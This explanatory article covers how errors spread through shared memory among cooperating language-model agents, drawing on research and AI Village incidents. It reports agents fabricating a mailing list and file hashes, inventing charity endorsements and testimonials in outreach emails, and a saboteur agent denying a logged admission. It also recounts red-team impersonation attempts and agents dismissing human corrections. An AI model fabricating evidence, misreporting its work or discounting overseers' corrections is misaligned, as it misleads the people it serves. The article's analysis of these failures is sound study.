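# How mistaken beliefs spread through shared records among cooperating language-model agents

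## How an error in a shared record becomes another agent's premise

Teams of AI agents usually coordinate through text that all of them can read, such as a group chat, a pool of messages, a memory store or a folder of files. A shared record is any text that several agents can read and at least one can write. When one agent enters a false statement in a shared record, even by accident, others may take it as true and build on it. What they write can then make the false statement look better supported.

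An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools and a goal. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same definition. At each turn of the loop, the model produces an action, such as a web search, a file edit or a message to another agent. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next action. Several agents that interact form a multi-agent system. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes such systems as a way to solve problems too complex for any single agent.

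A model's context is the text available to it when it produces its next output. It includes the agent's instructions, the messages so far, the results of its tools and any notes the surrounding software has loaded. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has no other information. It knows about yesterday's session only if today's context includes a note about it, and it knows what another agent saw only if a description reaches it as text. An agent that reads "the client approved the budget" therefore cannot recall the meeting to check. It can use its tools to look for other evidence, or it can accept the sentence.

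Some sentences in a record are hallucinations, statements a model presents as fact without support from its evidence. A hallucination reads much like an accurate report because the model writes both in the same style. Other false entries start from real evidence, as when an agent misreads a table or records something that later stops being true.

### Four kinds of shared record

Teams keep shared records because their members need each other's results, often long after the member that produced them has finished. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) gives the example of a research agent whose finding other agents need hours or days later, some to combine it with other material and others to verify or report it. Without a record, each of them would have to repeat the research.

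The simplest arrangement is a group chat. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, a coordinating program picks which agent speaks next and broadcasts each reply to all the others, so each agent has the complete conversation before its turn. One tutorial example pairs a researcher agent, which gathers facts, with a writer agent. The writer's instructions are to compose the answer from "any notes provided", and they do not mention checking those notes.

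A message pool is more selective. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name, modelled on a software company, whose agents act as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. They publish structured documents to a common pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds of document relevant to its role. The architect mainly follows the product manager's requirements and rarely needs the tester's output. Subscriptions reduce the amount of irrelevant text each agent receives, but they also limit which agents can notice a mistake. An error in the requirements goes directly to the architect, whose job is to build on them.

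Memory stores persist after a conversation ends. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a store made of files that many agents can use at once, with different permissions. For example, a company might let all its agents read one central store but write only to the stores for individual users. A log records which agent and session produced each memory. In many other stores, an agent sends a query and gets back the entries closest to it in meaning. Retrieval then depends on an entry's subject, so a false entry about the right subject comes back as readily as a true one.

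Agents can also work on common files. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, sixteen agents share one code repository as they write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Each agent starts in a fresh environment with no context. It orients itself by reading README and progress files that earlier agents left, and it claims a task by putting a small text file in a particular folder. Agents stuck on a bug often keep a running document of approaches that failed. If an agent wrongly listed a sound approach there, later agents would have a reason not to try it.

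### One false entry, step by step

Suppose four agents that share a memory store are preparing a company's move to a new payment service. One of them reads the service's documentation, which mentions no limit on the number of requests, but writes in its notes, "The payment service accepts 100 requests a minute." Many services have such limits and the figure is plausible, but the agent made it up.

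Another agent has to schedule the nightly run of 60,000 invoices. It queries the store for facts about the payment service and gets the entry back. The entry appears in the agent's context as text, just like its instructions and tool results. The agent could check it by opening the documentation or sending a burst of test requests, but its task is to make the schedule and the entry is worded as a settled fact, so it does the arithmetic. At 100 a minute, 60,000 invoices take 600 minutes, or ten hours, and the company allows eight. The agent splits the run over two nights and records: "Rate limiting stretches the invoice run to about ten hours. Run now split."

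This is an example of write-back, in which an agent reads a claim in the shared record and enters it again, in the same or different words. The new entry omits the figure of 100 and doesn't look like a copy, so a reader could easily suppose that somebody had run the job and timed it. A third agent, which has to find out whether the limit is real before the company pays for a faster plan, now retrieves both entries. It finds a limit and, apparently, a job that the limit slowed down. It adds a third entry, "Limit confirmed by the invoice run," although the store contains no evidence of the limit.

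Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* that an agent that restates a retrieved belief adds agreement without independent evidence. For example, suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether the limit exists, and its source reports such a limit four times as often when it exists as when it does not. One report moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second report from an equally reliable, independent source moves them to 16 to 1, about 94%. A copy of the first report should leave the probability at 80%, because the copy would exist whether or not the limit did. A reader that mistakes the copy for an independent report will still move to about 94%.

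The same mistake can be part of a system's design. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) discusses systems that settle a question by counting the memory entries on each side. This works when the entries are independent, but it produces a false majority when several of them come from one source. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs each entry's lineage, the chain of sources it came from.

Write-back also makes an error hard to remove. If someone deletes the invented limit, the split schedule and the "confirmation" remain. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, that a retraction has to reach every derived copy, across every agent that read the original. A lone agent that rereads its own notes can mislead itself in the same way, but in a team the reader did not see the work behind the note.

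### How summaries lose the doubt

The agent in the example had no doubts to record. Often the author of an entry does express doubt, but the hedge is lost later, usually when the entry is summarised. Long-running agents condense their text because a context can hold only so much. In one form of this, which Anthropic calls compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit and continues from the summary. An assistant agent that has worked through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) may also return a summary of only one or two thousand. Anthropic warns that compressing too hard can lose details whose importance becomes apparent only later.

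Expressions of doubt are especially easy to lose. Developers tune memory systems to keep text short, answer quickly and retrieve the right item. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, observes that each of these aims favours cutting whatever a later question is unlikely to ask for. Words like "reportedly", source names and dates are usually cut first. Suppose the payment agent had been more careful and written, "A forum post from last year suggests a limit of about 100 requests a minute; I have not tested this." A competent summary might read, "Limit: 100 requests a minute." Anyone who looks up the limit gets the same figure from either version, but only the longer one includes a reason to check it.

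Even a full-length paraphrase can do this. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a radiology report that lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible cause of an enlarged space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase attributes the enlarged space to that disease. A doctor who had only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for it.

A stored fact can mislead an agent by going out of date, just as it can by losing a hedge. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone mentions in passing that a colleague, Alice, has become an administrator. This is true at the time, but she later loses the role in a session that the agent never sees. Memory software that turns conversations into stored facts keeps the statement that Alice was promoted to administrator, with no sign that it may be out of date. An agent that controls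 access to the company's systems therefore has good reason to let her in.

When software merges several entries into one, it also loses the record of where they came from. Margalit and colleagues describe a write to shared memory as having five parts: the agent that wrote it, the content, who may read it, its time, and its provenance, or where it came from. They use the term "provenance collapse" for the loss of that last part, when nobody can trace a memory back to its writer, source or date. Ding and colleagues regard summarising as a common cause, because it turns many sourced episodes into one unsourced statement. Summarising the three entries about the payment service would produce a single confident line, and a suspicious reader could no longer see that two of the entries derived from the third. The software that merges entries may have had no part in the work they describe. Anthropic's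 *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes through past sessions and memory stores and reorganises what a group of agents has recorded. Developers can review its changes before they take effect or let it update the memory automatically.

As a remedy, Kwon suggests recording doubt in labelled fields instead of in phrasing. Every entry would have fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and the date at which it held, on the theory that a summariser drops what looks like wording but keeps what looks like content. The grammar of some human languages similarly requires speakers to mark whether they saw a thing, inferred it or heard it from someone else. However, labels can preserve only the doubts an author had, and the agent that invented the request limit would presumably have entered "asserted" in the certainty field.

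### Presence, adoption and false consensus

A false claim can appear in a shared record without every agent that mentions it adopting it. An agent adopts a claim when it asserts the claim or relies on it as a premise. Suppose the fourth agent in the payment team writes, "Our notes give a limit of 100 requests a minute, but the documentation has none, so I am ignoring it." This entry repeats the claim, but the agent has not adopted it. The scheduling agent did adopt it, in an entry that never repeats the figure. A search of the record for "100 requests" would therefore count the agent that rejected the claim and miss the one that acted on it.

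A group has reached false consensus when most of its agents hold the same false claim and keep holding it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) assigns each agent a probability of adopting the claim in each round of work, and uses these probabilities to define S(t), a measure of how much of the system the error covers in round t. False consensus occurs when S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. For example, suppose coverage is simply the share of agents that have adopted the claim, the threshold is one half, and the required duration is three rounds. A group of five reaches false consensus if four agents hold the claim for three rounds, but not if three adopt it and two of them drop it in the next round.

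An error can cause harm even if only one agent adopts it, if that agent sends the payment or deletes the file. Even when all the agents agree on an error, it may not have spread from one to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways that agents can reach consensus. They may move towards the position that the others seem to hold, or they may run on the same underlying model and make the same mistake separately. The first requires the shared record, but the second can happen without it.

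### More readers, more checks or more victims

Many designers expect a team to be safer than a single agent. Hong and colleagues built MetaGPT partly in the hope that agents with different expertise would verify intermediate results and so reduce errors. If each of n readers independently has a probability p of spotting a false entry, the probability that at least one of them spots it rises with n and equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20%, five readers catch the error 67% of the time and ten catch it 89%.

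More readers could also mean more agents misled. If each of n readers adopts the error with probability q, the average number misled is n times q. At 50%, that is two or three agents out of five, or five out of ten. Agents that write the error back into the record can then raise q for later readers. Christine Kozobarich describes this compounding in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, writing about the AI Village, a long-running public project in which agents share a chat and documents. She writes that the danger of a hallucination in a group is that other agents pick it up, document it and base decisions on it.

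The two calculations are consistent, since a larger team can be more likely to contain someone who notices an error and also contain more agents that act on it. The formula for catching errors assumes that readers cross-check a claim, testing it against evidence that does not come from that claim. The third payment agent checked the entry against another entry derived from it, and for such a reader p is close to zero. The formula also makes the strong assumption that readers are independent. Ten copies of one model that all find the same false figure plausible may be little more likely to catch the error than a single reader.

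When an agent catches an error, the correction has to reach the agents that have already relied on it. If the fourth agent records its objection in a file that the scheduling agent has no reason to open again, the invoices will still go out over two nights.

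## The contact list that never existed

In June 2025, four agents in the AI Village spent about four working days looking for a list of 93 people that one of them had made up. Visitors to the project told them that no such list existed, but they kept looking. No one has shown that the error was deliberate. The agents had tools that could have exposed it on the first day.

### The Village and its memory files

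AI Digest, a charity that tries to show the public what current AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025. *Introducing the AI Village*, by its founder Adam Binksmith, describes giving four agents a computer each, a shared group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. They raised $1,984 in 38 days. AI Digest replaces models as newer ones come out. By June, according to its timeline, the four were o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They ran for two hours every weekday, and each had a Google account with email, Docs and Drive. The public could watch them work and post in their chat.

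Each agent also had its own memory file, which the others could not read. Binksmith explains how these files worked at the time in The Cognitive Revolution's July 2025 interview *The AI Village*. An agent could add a line to its file after sending a chat message or finishing a session at its computer, and the whole file appeared in its later prompts. When the file grew too long, the same model rewrote it more briefly and could correct or drop entries. The chat was the shared record, but a claim made there could end up in four private files.

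Binksmith had encouraged the agents to rely on these files. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a summary of the days before the event project began, reports that he kept finding them stuck trying to share Google Docs with each other. On 14 May he advised them to record things in memory instead, and they saved his advice with labels so they wouldn't delete it later.

The Village has since grown to more than 15 agents as of June 2026, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. They are usually split between two chat rooms and run four hours a day. The software now prompts an agent to update its memory after every 40 actions. An agent can also ask about a past period, and another model answers from the chat transcript. Binksmith did not mention such a tool when he listed the agents' tools in the 2025 interview.

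### From an invented list to a four-day search

In mid-May the agents took on a new goal, to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They called the story *Resonance*. o3 led the search for a venue, using a budget it had made up, but after several weeks the agents still had nowhere to hold the event. On 10 June Binksmith told them to pick a public park, and they chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter.

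AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* has the fullest account of what came next. o3 told Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people, which o3 had invented. Sonnet took this as an instruction to make a file and created an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then tried to recover the missing contents.

Nobody has established why o3 invented the list. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a later AI Digest post by Tekofsky, describes a habit that could explain it. When o3 lacked real data, it often made up plausible placeholders, such as a name and password for a Twitter account, and later treated them as real. Tekofsky suspects that the warning "this is made up" gets lost when o3 shortens its memory. If that happened here, o3's own notes led it to treat the list as real before it misled anyone else.

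The search in Google Drive went on for hours. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day summary of the project, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character string computed from a file's contents, and people use it to show that two copies of a file are identical.

Several visitors told the agents that the file had never existed, but this had no effect. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and its version contained only the agents themselves and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version also had three contacts at venues, and o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets.

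On 13 June Binksmith wrote in the chat that he had heard the agents believed their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. He told them this was wrong, and that one of them had probably hallucinated it and the rest had recorded it in their memories. His message doesn't mention a mailing list, but AI Digest presents it as a correction of the same false belief. If it was, the agents had by then come to believe that the 93 contacts were people who had signed up through the form and whose responses had been lost.

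The agents eventually accepted the correction. According to the recap, they gave up after four days and recognised that the list had never existed, though the recap does not attribute this to Binksmith's message in particular. On Monday 16 June, the next working day, Opus opened the actual sign-up form and found eight real responses. Until then the agents had thought nobody was coming. Two days later, 23 people came to the park.

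The date when o3 invented the list is less certain. The day-by-day summary covers the list under 3 June, a week before the agents chose the park, while the recap places the invention after that choice. The recap is probably right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, and AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warns that the models writing such summaries could not see inside the agents' computer sessions. A search from Tuesday 10 June to Friday 13 June would also have lasted four working days, or eight hours of running time.

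That agrees with AI Digest's review of the year, Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026), which puts the loss at more than eight hours of every agent's time. The Village worked on the event for 48 hours in total, so the search took about a sixth of the time available, during the last full week before it.

### The checks the agents had

When o3 first mentioned the list, the others could have asked where the names came from. Sonnet had only just made a sign-up form, so 93 contacts should have seemed like a lot. However, nobody else could read o3's memory, and o3 might have gathered the names in a computer session that the others had not followed, so the fact that they had never heard of the list was only weak evidence against it. Asking o3 to paste a few of the names into the chat would have been a better check.

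Sonnet's empty file made the story more convincing because it had the right title and no contents, as a failed export would. An agent that checked who created the file and when would have seen that Sonnet made it after o3's request, so it was not evidence that an earlier list had existed.

The agents should have given the failed searches more weight, but they had good reason to distrust Google Drive. In May they had repeatedly met "not found" errors when they tried to open their shared project folder, and Gemini reported one such error seventeen times in quick succession. In June o3 kept posting links with the ends cut off, so everyone got the same kind of error for forms that did exist.

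How much a failed search should lower an agent's confidence depends on how often Drive hides real files. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the list exists (odds of 9 to 1). If there is no list, a search is certain to fail. If Drive also hides half of all real files, one failed search lowers the odds only to 4.5 to 1, and the agent is still 82% sure. If Drive hides just one real file in twenty, the agent's confidence falls to 31%. Four agents who search the same Drive and suspect the same fault learn little more than one of them would.

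An agent could have tested Drive by searching for a file that everyone knew was there. Finding that file but not the list would have made a fault in Drive a much weaker explanation. Later, in September 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to help one another with recurring difficulties. AI Digest's *o3* quotes o3's reply that it tended to blame outside bugs, including "Drive glitches", when its own approach might be at fault. o3 wanted teammates to ask whether anyone else could reproduce a problem, but that question would not have helped with the list, because every agent that searched would also have failed to find it.

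The hashes were misleading evidence. They seemed to prove that o3 had seen the list, because computing a file's hash requires the file. Another agent could verify them only by hashing the same file, which nobody could produce.

The visitors knew more than any of the agents because they could watch all four at work. But the agents had learned to be careful with them. Some visitors gave good advice, while others tried to distract the agents or talk them out of their instructions, and at one point Opus kept a list in its memory of which visitors were helpful and which were not. The chat also did not mark staff messages, so an agent had to remember which names belonged to the people in charge.

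Opus's mailbox was the best place to check whether the contact list had ever existed. If 93 people had given their addresses, some of them would probably have left a trace in somebody's email, and that evidence did not depend on Drive. Opus found no such people. It could have concluded that the list was imaginary, but it was trying to replace the list, so it took what addresses it could find. A later reader might have mistaken the replacement for the recovered original.

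Each of the four agents could find the list in its own memory file, so their memories seemed to confirm one another. A flat denial would not have explained this agreement. Binksmith's message explained it by tracing all four entries to a single source, which meant that together they were no stronger evidence than one agent's word.

### Sycophancy or copied memories

Tekofsky's review attributes the spread of the false belief to "sycophantic agreement", in which models agree with others at the expense of accuracy. The team's earlier explanations were simpler. Binksmith's message in June 2025 mentioned only a hallucination that everyone had recorded. The July recap describes the other agents as prone to take claims at face value and write them into memory. In his interview, Binksmith likewise said that o3 could "poison the well" with false reports, which the other agents then put in their memories.

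A sycophantic agent goes along with a claim it has some reason to doubt, whereas an agent that copies a claim may have no reason to doubt it. It hears from another agent that a list exists, makes a note, and in its next session finds the note in its own file, where it looks like something the agent already knows. The belief can then last for days without any agent agreeing to it again.

Most of what AI Digest has published fits copying at least as well as sycophancy. When o3 first mentioned the list, the other agents had little evidence that it didn't exist, and people also tend to believe a colleague who says that a file exists. AI Digest's profile of o3 includes figures that might suggest sycophancy. In a sample of 192 requests from o3's time in the Village, other agents agreed to 96% and carried out 71%. But o3 agreed to all 51 requests that others made of it, so agreeing was normal in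 the Village. The figures also concern requests, and an agent can agree to look for a file without being sure that it exists.

The agents resisted the visitors, which is evidence that they do not generally agree with whoever is speaking, but they could still tend to agree with teammates.

On 15 May, before the mistake about the contact list, o3 proposed to pay for a venue with a shared Village credit card. Binksmith replied that there was no card and that o3 had probably hallucinated it, and the agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales. He caught that claim before the agents had spent days acting on it. By the time he stepped in about the list, they had four memories, an empty file and a long search to account for. This supports the idea that recorded copies made the belief harder to remove, but the cases also differ because visitors were the first to try to correct the agents about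 the list, while Binksmith himself corrected them about the card. His correction only partly worked, since the agents gave up the card but were soon ranking expensive venues based on o3's imaginary budget.

Copying is therefore enough to explain how the belief spread and why it lasted, though sycophancy may have made the other agents less likely to question o3 at the start. The agents' chat messages and memory entries, which AI Digest shares with approved researchers as part of its dataset, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If an agent searched for the list, found nothing and recorded it as real only after a teammate insisted, that would suggest sycophancy. If it recorded the list as soon as o3 mentioned it and searched afterwards, copying would be the better explanation.

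Neither result would show how often such things happen. Tekofsky warns that the Village is not a controlled experiment and has only one continuing copy of each model, with one set of memories. The team also gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group. o3 left the Village in November 2025, after what Tekofsky describes as months of spreading false information.

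### The story about gaslighting

Kozobarich describes a similar case that ended differently. Agents in the Village hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents thought they were being gaslit. One of the Village's agents later wrote a history of the Village, celebrating this as the moment when the agents chose to trust their shared experience over the people in authority.

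Nothing published so far connects this episode to the contact-list story, though it could be read as the ending. Kozobarich gives neither a date nor the name of the document. Her agents searched for one day and rejected the correction, while the agents in the recap searched for four days and accepted it.

The history is weak evidence for either version. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in different software from the other agents, wrote it. According to AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)*, this copy joined in January 2026, seven months after the search for the list, so it had not witnessed anything that happened in the Village in 2025. It wrote more than ten historical documents in one day for a time-capsule project. If it was describing the contact list, it presented an error the agents had admitted as one they were proud of, and left that version for later agents to read.

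## False endorsements, denials and circular checks in live agent groups

In October 2025 the Village's agents spread another false claim. Unlike the contact list, which had no real source, this claim began with a real email that one of the agents misread. Within three days, the agents were writing letters that described a charity as an enthusiastic user of their software, though it had turned them down.

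### From a refusal to a global rollout

AI Digest asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a benefits screener, a web tool that helps people find out which support programmes they qualify for. *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), AI Digest's day-by-day summary, describes how the agents tried to advertise the screener on Reddit, which blocked them. On 28 October they began emailing charities instead. They wrote to more than 50 organisations. The next day they found bounced messages, a few automatic replies and a polite refusal from Heifer International.

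Tekofsky reports that Heifer refused twice, with different representatives writing to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representative who wrote to Sonnet said only that Heifer couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex, and gave no opinion of the screener. Kozobarich thinks this reply was probably automated. Sonnet nevertheless reasoned that it "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had "declined" the screener but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

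According to Kozobarich, the agents then saved the validation to memory as something to include in all future outreach. This turned a claim about Heifer into an instruction, and an agent can follow an instruction to mention Heifer's support without checking whether Heifer gave any.

The claim grew as the agents wrote more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable", and told another charity that Heifer had tested its loading speed, a test that o3 had run. In another email, it named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener. In other emails, agents wrote that Heifer's teams were checking the eligibility of more than 100 million people and saving 90% of their manual screening time.

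Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling case, because it had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory file contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and its first emails mixed the two. Tens of emails later, it was describing the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Tekofsky's best explanation is doublethink, in which the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

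At first, though, the two entries didn't quite contradict each other. An organisation can decline a proposal and still like the tool, and Opus had no particular reason to think that Sonnet had misread its mail. Opus could have asked Sonnet to paste the reply into the chat. But nothing in the memory file supported the later claim of a global deployment, so Opus needed no new evidence to reject it.

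Sonnet 4.5's misreading can't explain all the exaggeration. In a separate campaign, the agents emailed games journalists and podcast hosts about a word puzzle, with no mistaken endorsement to build on. Most began accurately but started inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the puzzle in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials. When 3.7 Sonnet invented figures for the number of players, it mentioned only "traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. The agents would probably have exaggerated to the charities anyway, but Sonnet 4.5's report gave them a real organisation to exaggerate about.

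It is also unclear how much of this was honest error. Sonnet 4.5's first reading looks like a mistake. The later emails are harder to classify, although Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, but the other agents often sent about that many before their first false one.

No charity took up the screener. The Claude models tried to send about 300 emails across the two campaigns, mostly to addresses they had made up, so only a few dozen reached anyone. AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited email. The original misreading remains in the day-by-day summary, where Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener".

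### The confession that other agents stopped believing

In the Heifer case, the agents were too trusting. A game in March 2026 gave them reasons to distrust one another, which led to different mistakes.

AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules for a project in which agents had to build a role-playing game for web browsers. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to hide references to eggs in the game. Saboteurs had to keep their role secret and record it only in their private memory. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect, who had to leave the project until the next day.

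Twelve agents took part, so there were two saboteurs a day on average, and only about one day in nine would have none. Some suspicion was therefore reasonable, but before any evidence came in, each agent had a five-in-six chance of being innocent.

Sonnet 4.5 posted a routine progress update in which it mentioned that it had rolled a one and was a saboteur. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out the admission, and Sonnet denied having made it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs. Sonnet replied, "Internal memory ≠ chat messages," and said the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

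Other agents began to doubt the evidence, and some couldn't find the message. Opus 4.5, which had been right, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its records.

Sonnet's explanation relied on the real difference between private notes and chat messages, but it did not fit the facts. Opus 4.5 was unlikely to have confused the two, because it could only read Sonnet's memory file through the Village's website, which the rules forbade. The denial was also weak evidence, since a saboteur who had slipped up would have good reason to deny it. Whether Sonnet was playing the game as instructed or had lost track of what it had posted, the agents that gave up a true belief made an honest mistake.

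Failed searches also led the agents to drop a true belief, even though another agent had already produced the message. Kozobarich doesn't explain why some agents couldn't find it, but an agent's prompt includes only recent chat, so an older message can easily be missing. The best check was to look up the chat at the time shown in the logs. In the earlier hunt for the contact list, the agents had kept a false belief despite days of failed searches.

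Opus 4.5's apology probably made matters worse. Withdrawing an unverified claim is usually a good habit, but a witness and a log supported this claim. An agent that had missed the original message would have read the apology as the witness changing its mind.

Kozobarich's article is the only source for this exchange. A false accusation in the same game has better support, because the organisers also describe it. Tekofsky, in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, explains that technical problems had kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, which made the other agents wary of it. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 examined the irregular spacing in a file by GPT-5. It converted the spaces into the letters E and G, got "EGGEEEGEEGGEEG", and treated this as a possible hidden egg. The agents voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which apologised, although it was not a saboteur on any day of the game.

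DeepSeek's method would have found an egg almost anywhere. If each of fourteen letters is E or G at random, the string contains "EGG" about 90% of the time. DeepSeek could have tested its method on files by other agents, where it would also have found many eggs. The unanimous vote added little evidence, since there is no sign that anyone ran such a test.

In another case, an agent recorded an error after the group had already received a correction. A technical failure had led the agents to vote out the copy of Opus 4.5 that runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The next day, a Village staff member confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them later recorded in memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A later session that relied on this note would have seen the accusation but not the correction.

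### Two agents and one Discord account

Agents can also reach the right answer through a check that could not have caught a wrong one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail.

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the group-chat service Discord, where it talked to its owner and in some cases to other agents. Four used the model Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 and belonged to a researcher called Andy.

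In early February, another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly decided that the email was a trick. They then looked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account answered, "I am still me, your creator." Both took this reply as proof. When they compared notes, one remarked that the other had "caught it too — good redundancy".

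The reply didn't show whether Andy still controlled his account, because a thief would have written the same thing. If Doug thought there was a 5% chance that someone had stolen the account, he should have kept that estimate after the reply, since a thief was as likely to send it as Andy was. Mira's agreement shouldn't have changed the estimate either, because she relied on the same account. Her agreement didn't provide redundancy in the engineering sense of a second part that still works when the first one fails, because she and Doug would both have been wrong if the account had been stolen.

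The agents had some evidence that did not depend on Discord, so their verdict was better founded than the circular check alone would make it. Mira noted that the email was urgent, appealed to authority and asked it to distrust established contacts, all of which are common in fraud. However, an owner who really had lost both accounts would also write urgently from an unfamiliar address and ask his agents not to trust the old accounts. Mira listed a real theft as one of three possibilities but did not reason through any of them.

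A useful check would have involved asking someone else. Shapira and colleagues point out that agents often can't reach a trusted third party outside the platforms that may be compromised. In this study, though, the researchers had the agents email other lab members, one of whom might have been able to ask Andy in person.

Doug and Mira did better when each had something different to report. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later described their work in a shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both, apparently to probe their systems. This was new evidence for Mira, which had not known about the requests to Doug, and Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues could not find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have gone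 back to complying as soon as the conversation left its context.

### The loan and the reported impersonation

In August 2026, agents in the Village recorded that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5. A human follower of the project has since argued, citing timestamps, that nobody did. The evidence favours the follower's account but is not conclusive.

The dispute began with a loan on Manifold Markets, a prediction-market site that uses a play currency called mana. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an AI-written profile, Opus 4.6's goal was to earn as much mana as it could. It started with 500 and borrowed another 5,000 through an arrangement that Opus 4.5 relayed. On 5 August it promised to repay the loan. Then, in a real security breach, someone stole its access token from a file that others could read and took 1,765 mana. Opus 4.6 later got the mana back. On 7 August it refused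 to repay the loan.

That morning, Opus 4.5 opened its messages with one Manifold user and found that it had apparently told the user about sending all of Opus 4.6's mana to the lender. It did not remember writing this, and the message contradicted the agents' new belief that outsiders were running a pressure campaign against Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 suspected that someone had hacked it.

floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, gives a simpler explanation. At about 2:24 on the previous afternoon, another user had asked Opus 4.5 to pass on a request that Opus 4.6 send its mana to the lender. Opus 4.5 relayed this to the agents' chat and also to the user whose messages it later found suspicious. Opus 4.6 declined. Opus 4.5 passed its answer to two other users but forgot this one, so their conversation contained the request without the refusal. The next day it no longer remembered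 the context.

This account is specific, and anyone can compare it with the Village's recordings, though floomf2653 warns that the timestamps may not be exact and at one point gives the wrong date for the afternoon in question. The case for an impersonator rests mostly on Opus 4.5 not remembering the messages, which is weak evidence because the agents forget whatever they haven't recorded. Opus 4.5 was also generally unreliable about its own messages. AI Digest's profile, *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes it typing emails without ever sending them and suspecting that it had claimed to post a reply when it hadn't. On the supposed impersonation, the profile only notes that a reader "later argued" that it was a gap in context.

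If floomf2653 is right, another agent made the mistake easier to believe. GLM-5.2, whose goal according to AI Digest's *GLM-5.2* was to maximise the wellbeing of AI systems, had been filing suspicious messages under a heading called "Pattern 14". On the afternoon of the theft it reached instance 58 and warned of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Opus 4.5 was already using the term "Pattern 14" when it read the strange messages, and GLM-5.2 filed its report of impersonation as instance 66. An agent that already expected manipulation had interpreted an ambiguous message, and GLM-5.2 then counted that interpretation as further evidence of manipulation.

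Three agents later drafted an article about the affair and introduced a second misreading. They wrote that dozens of Manifold users had each sent ten mana to restore Opus 4.6's balance after the theft. But Manifold charges ten mana to send a message, and floomf2653 explains that these users were paying to tell Opus 4.6 to repay its loan.

floomf2653 also argues that GLM-5.2's warnings helped turn Opus 4.6 against repayment. There is some support for this. Half an hour after the warning about a campaign, Opus 4.6 edited its memory file, replacing an instruction to ignore spam with one to "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". But when it refused to pay, it gave another reason, that repayment would contradict its goal. An agent with instructions to maximise its mana might have refused without any warnings.

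### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

Shapira and colleagues defend their method on the grounds that one well-documented counterexample can show that a system is vulnerable, although showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. They did not set out to estimate how often their agents fail, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt to cause a failure.

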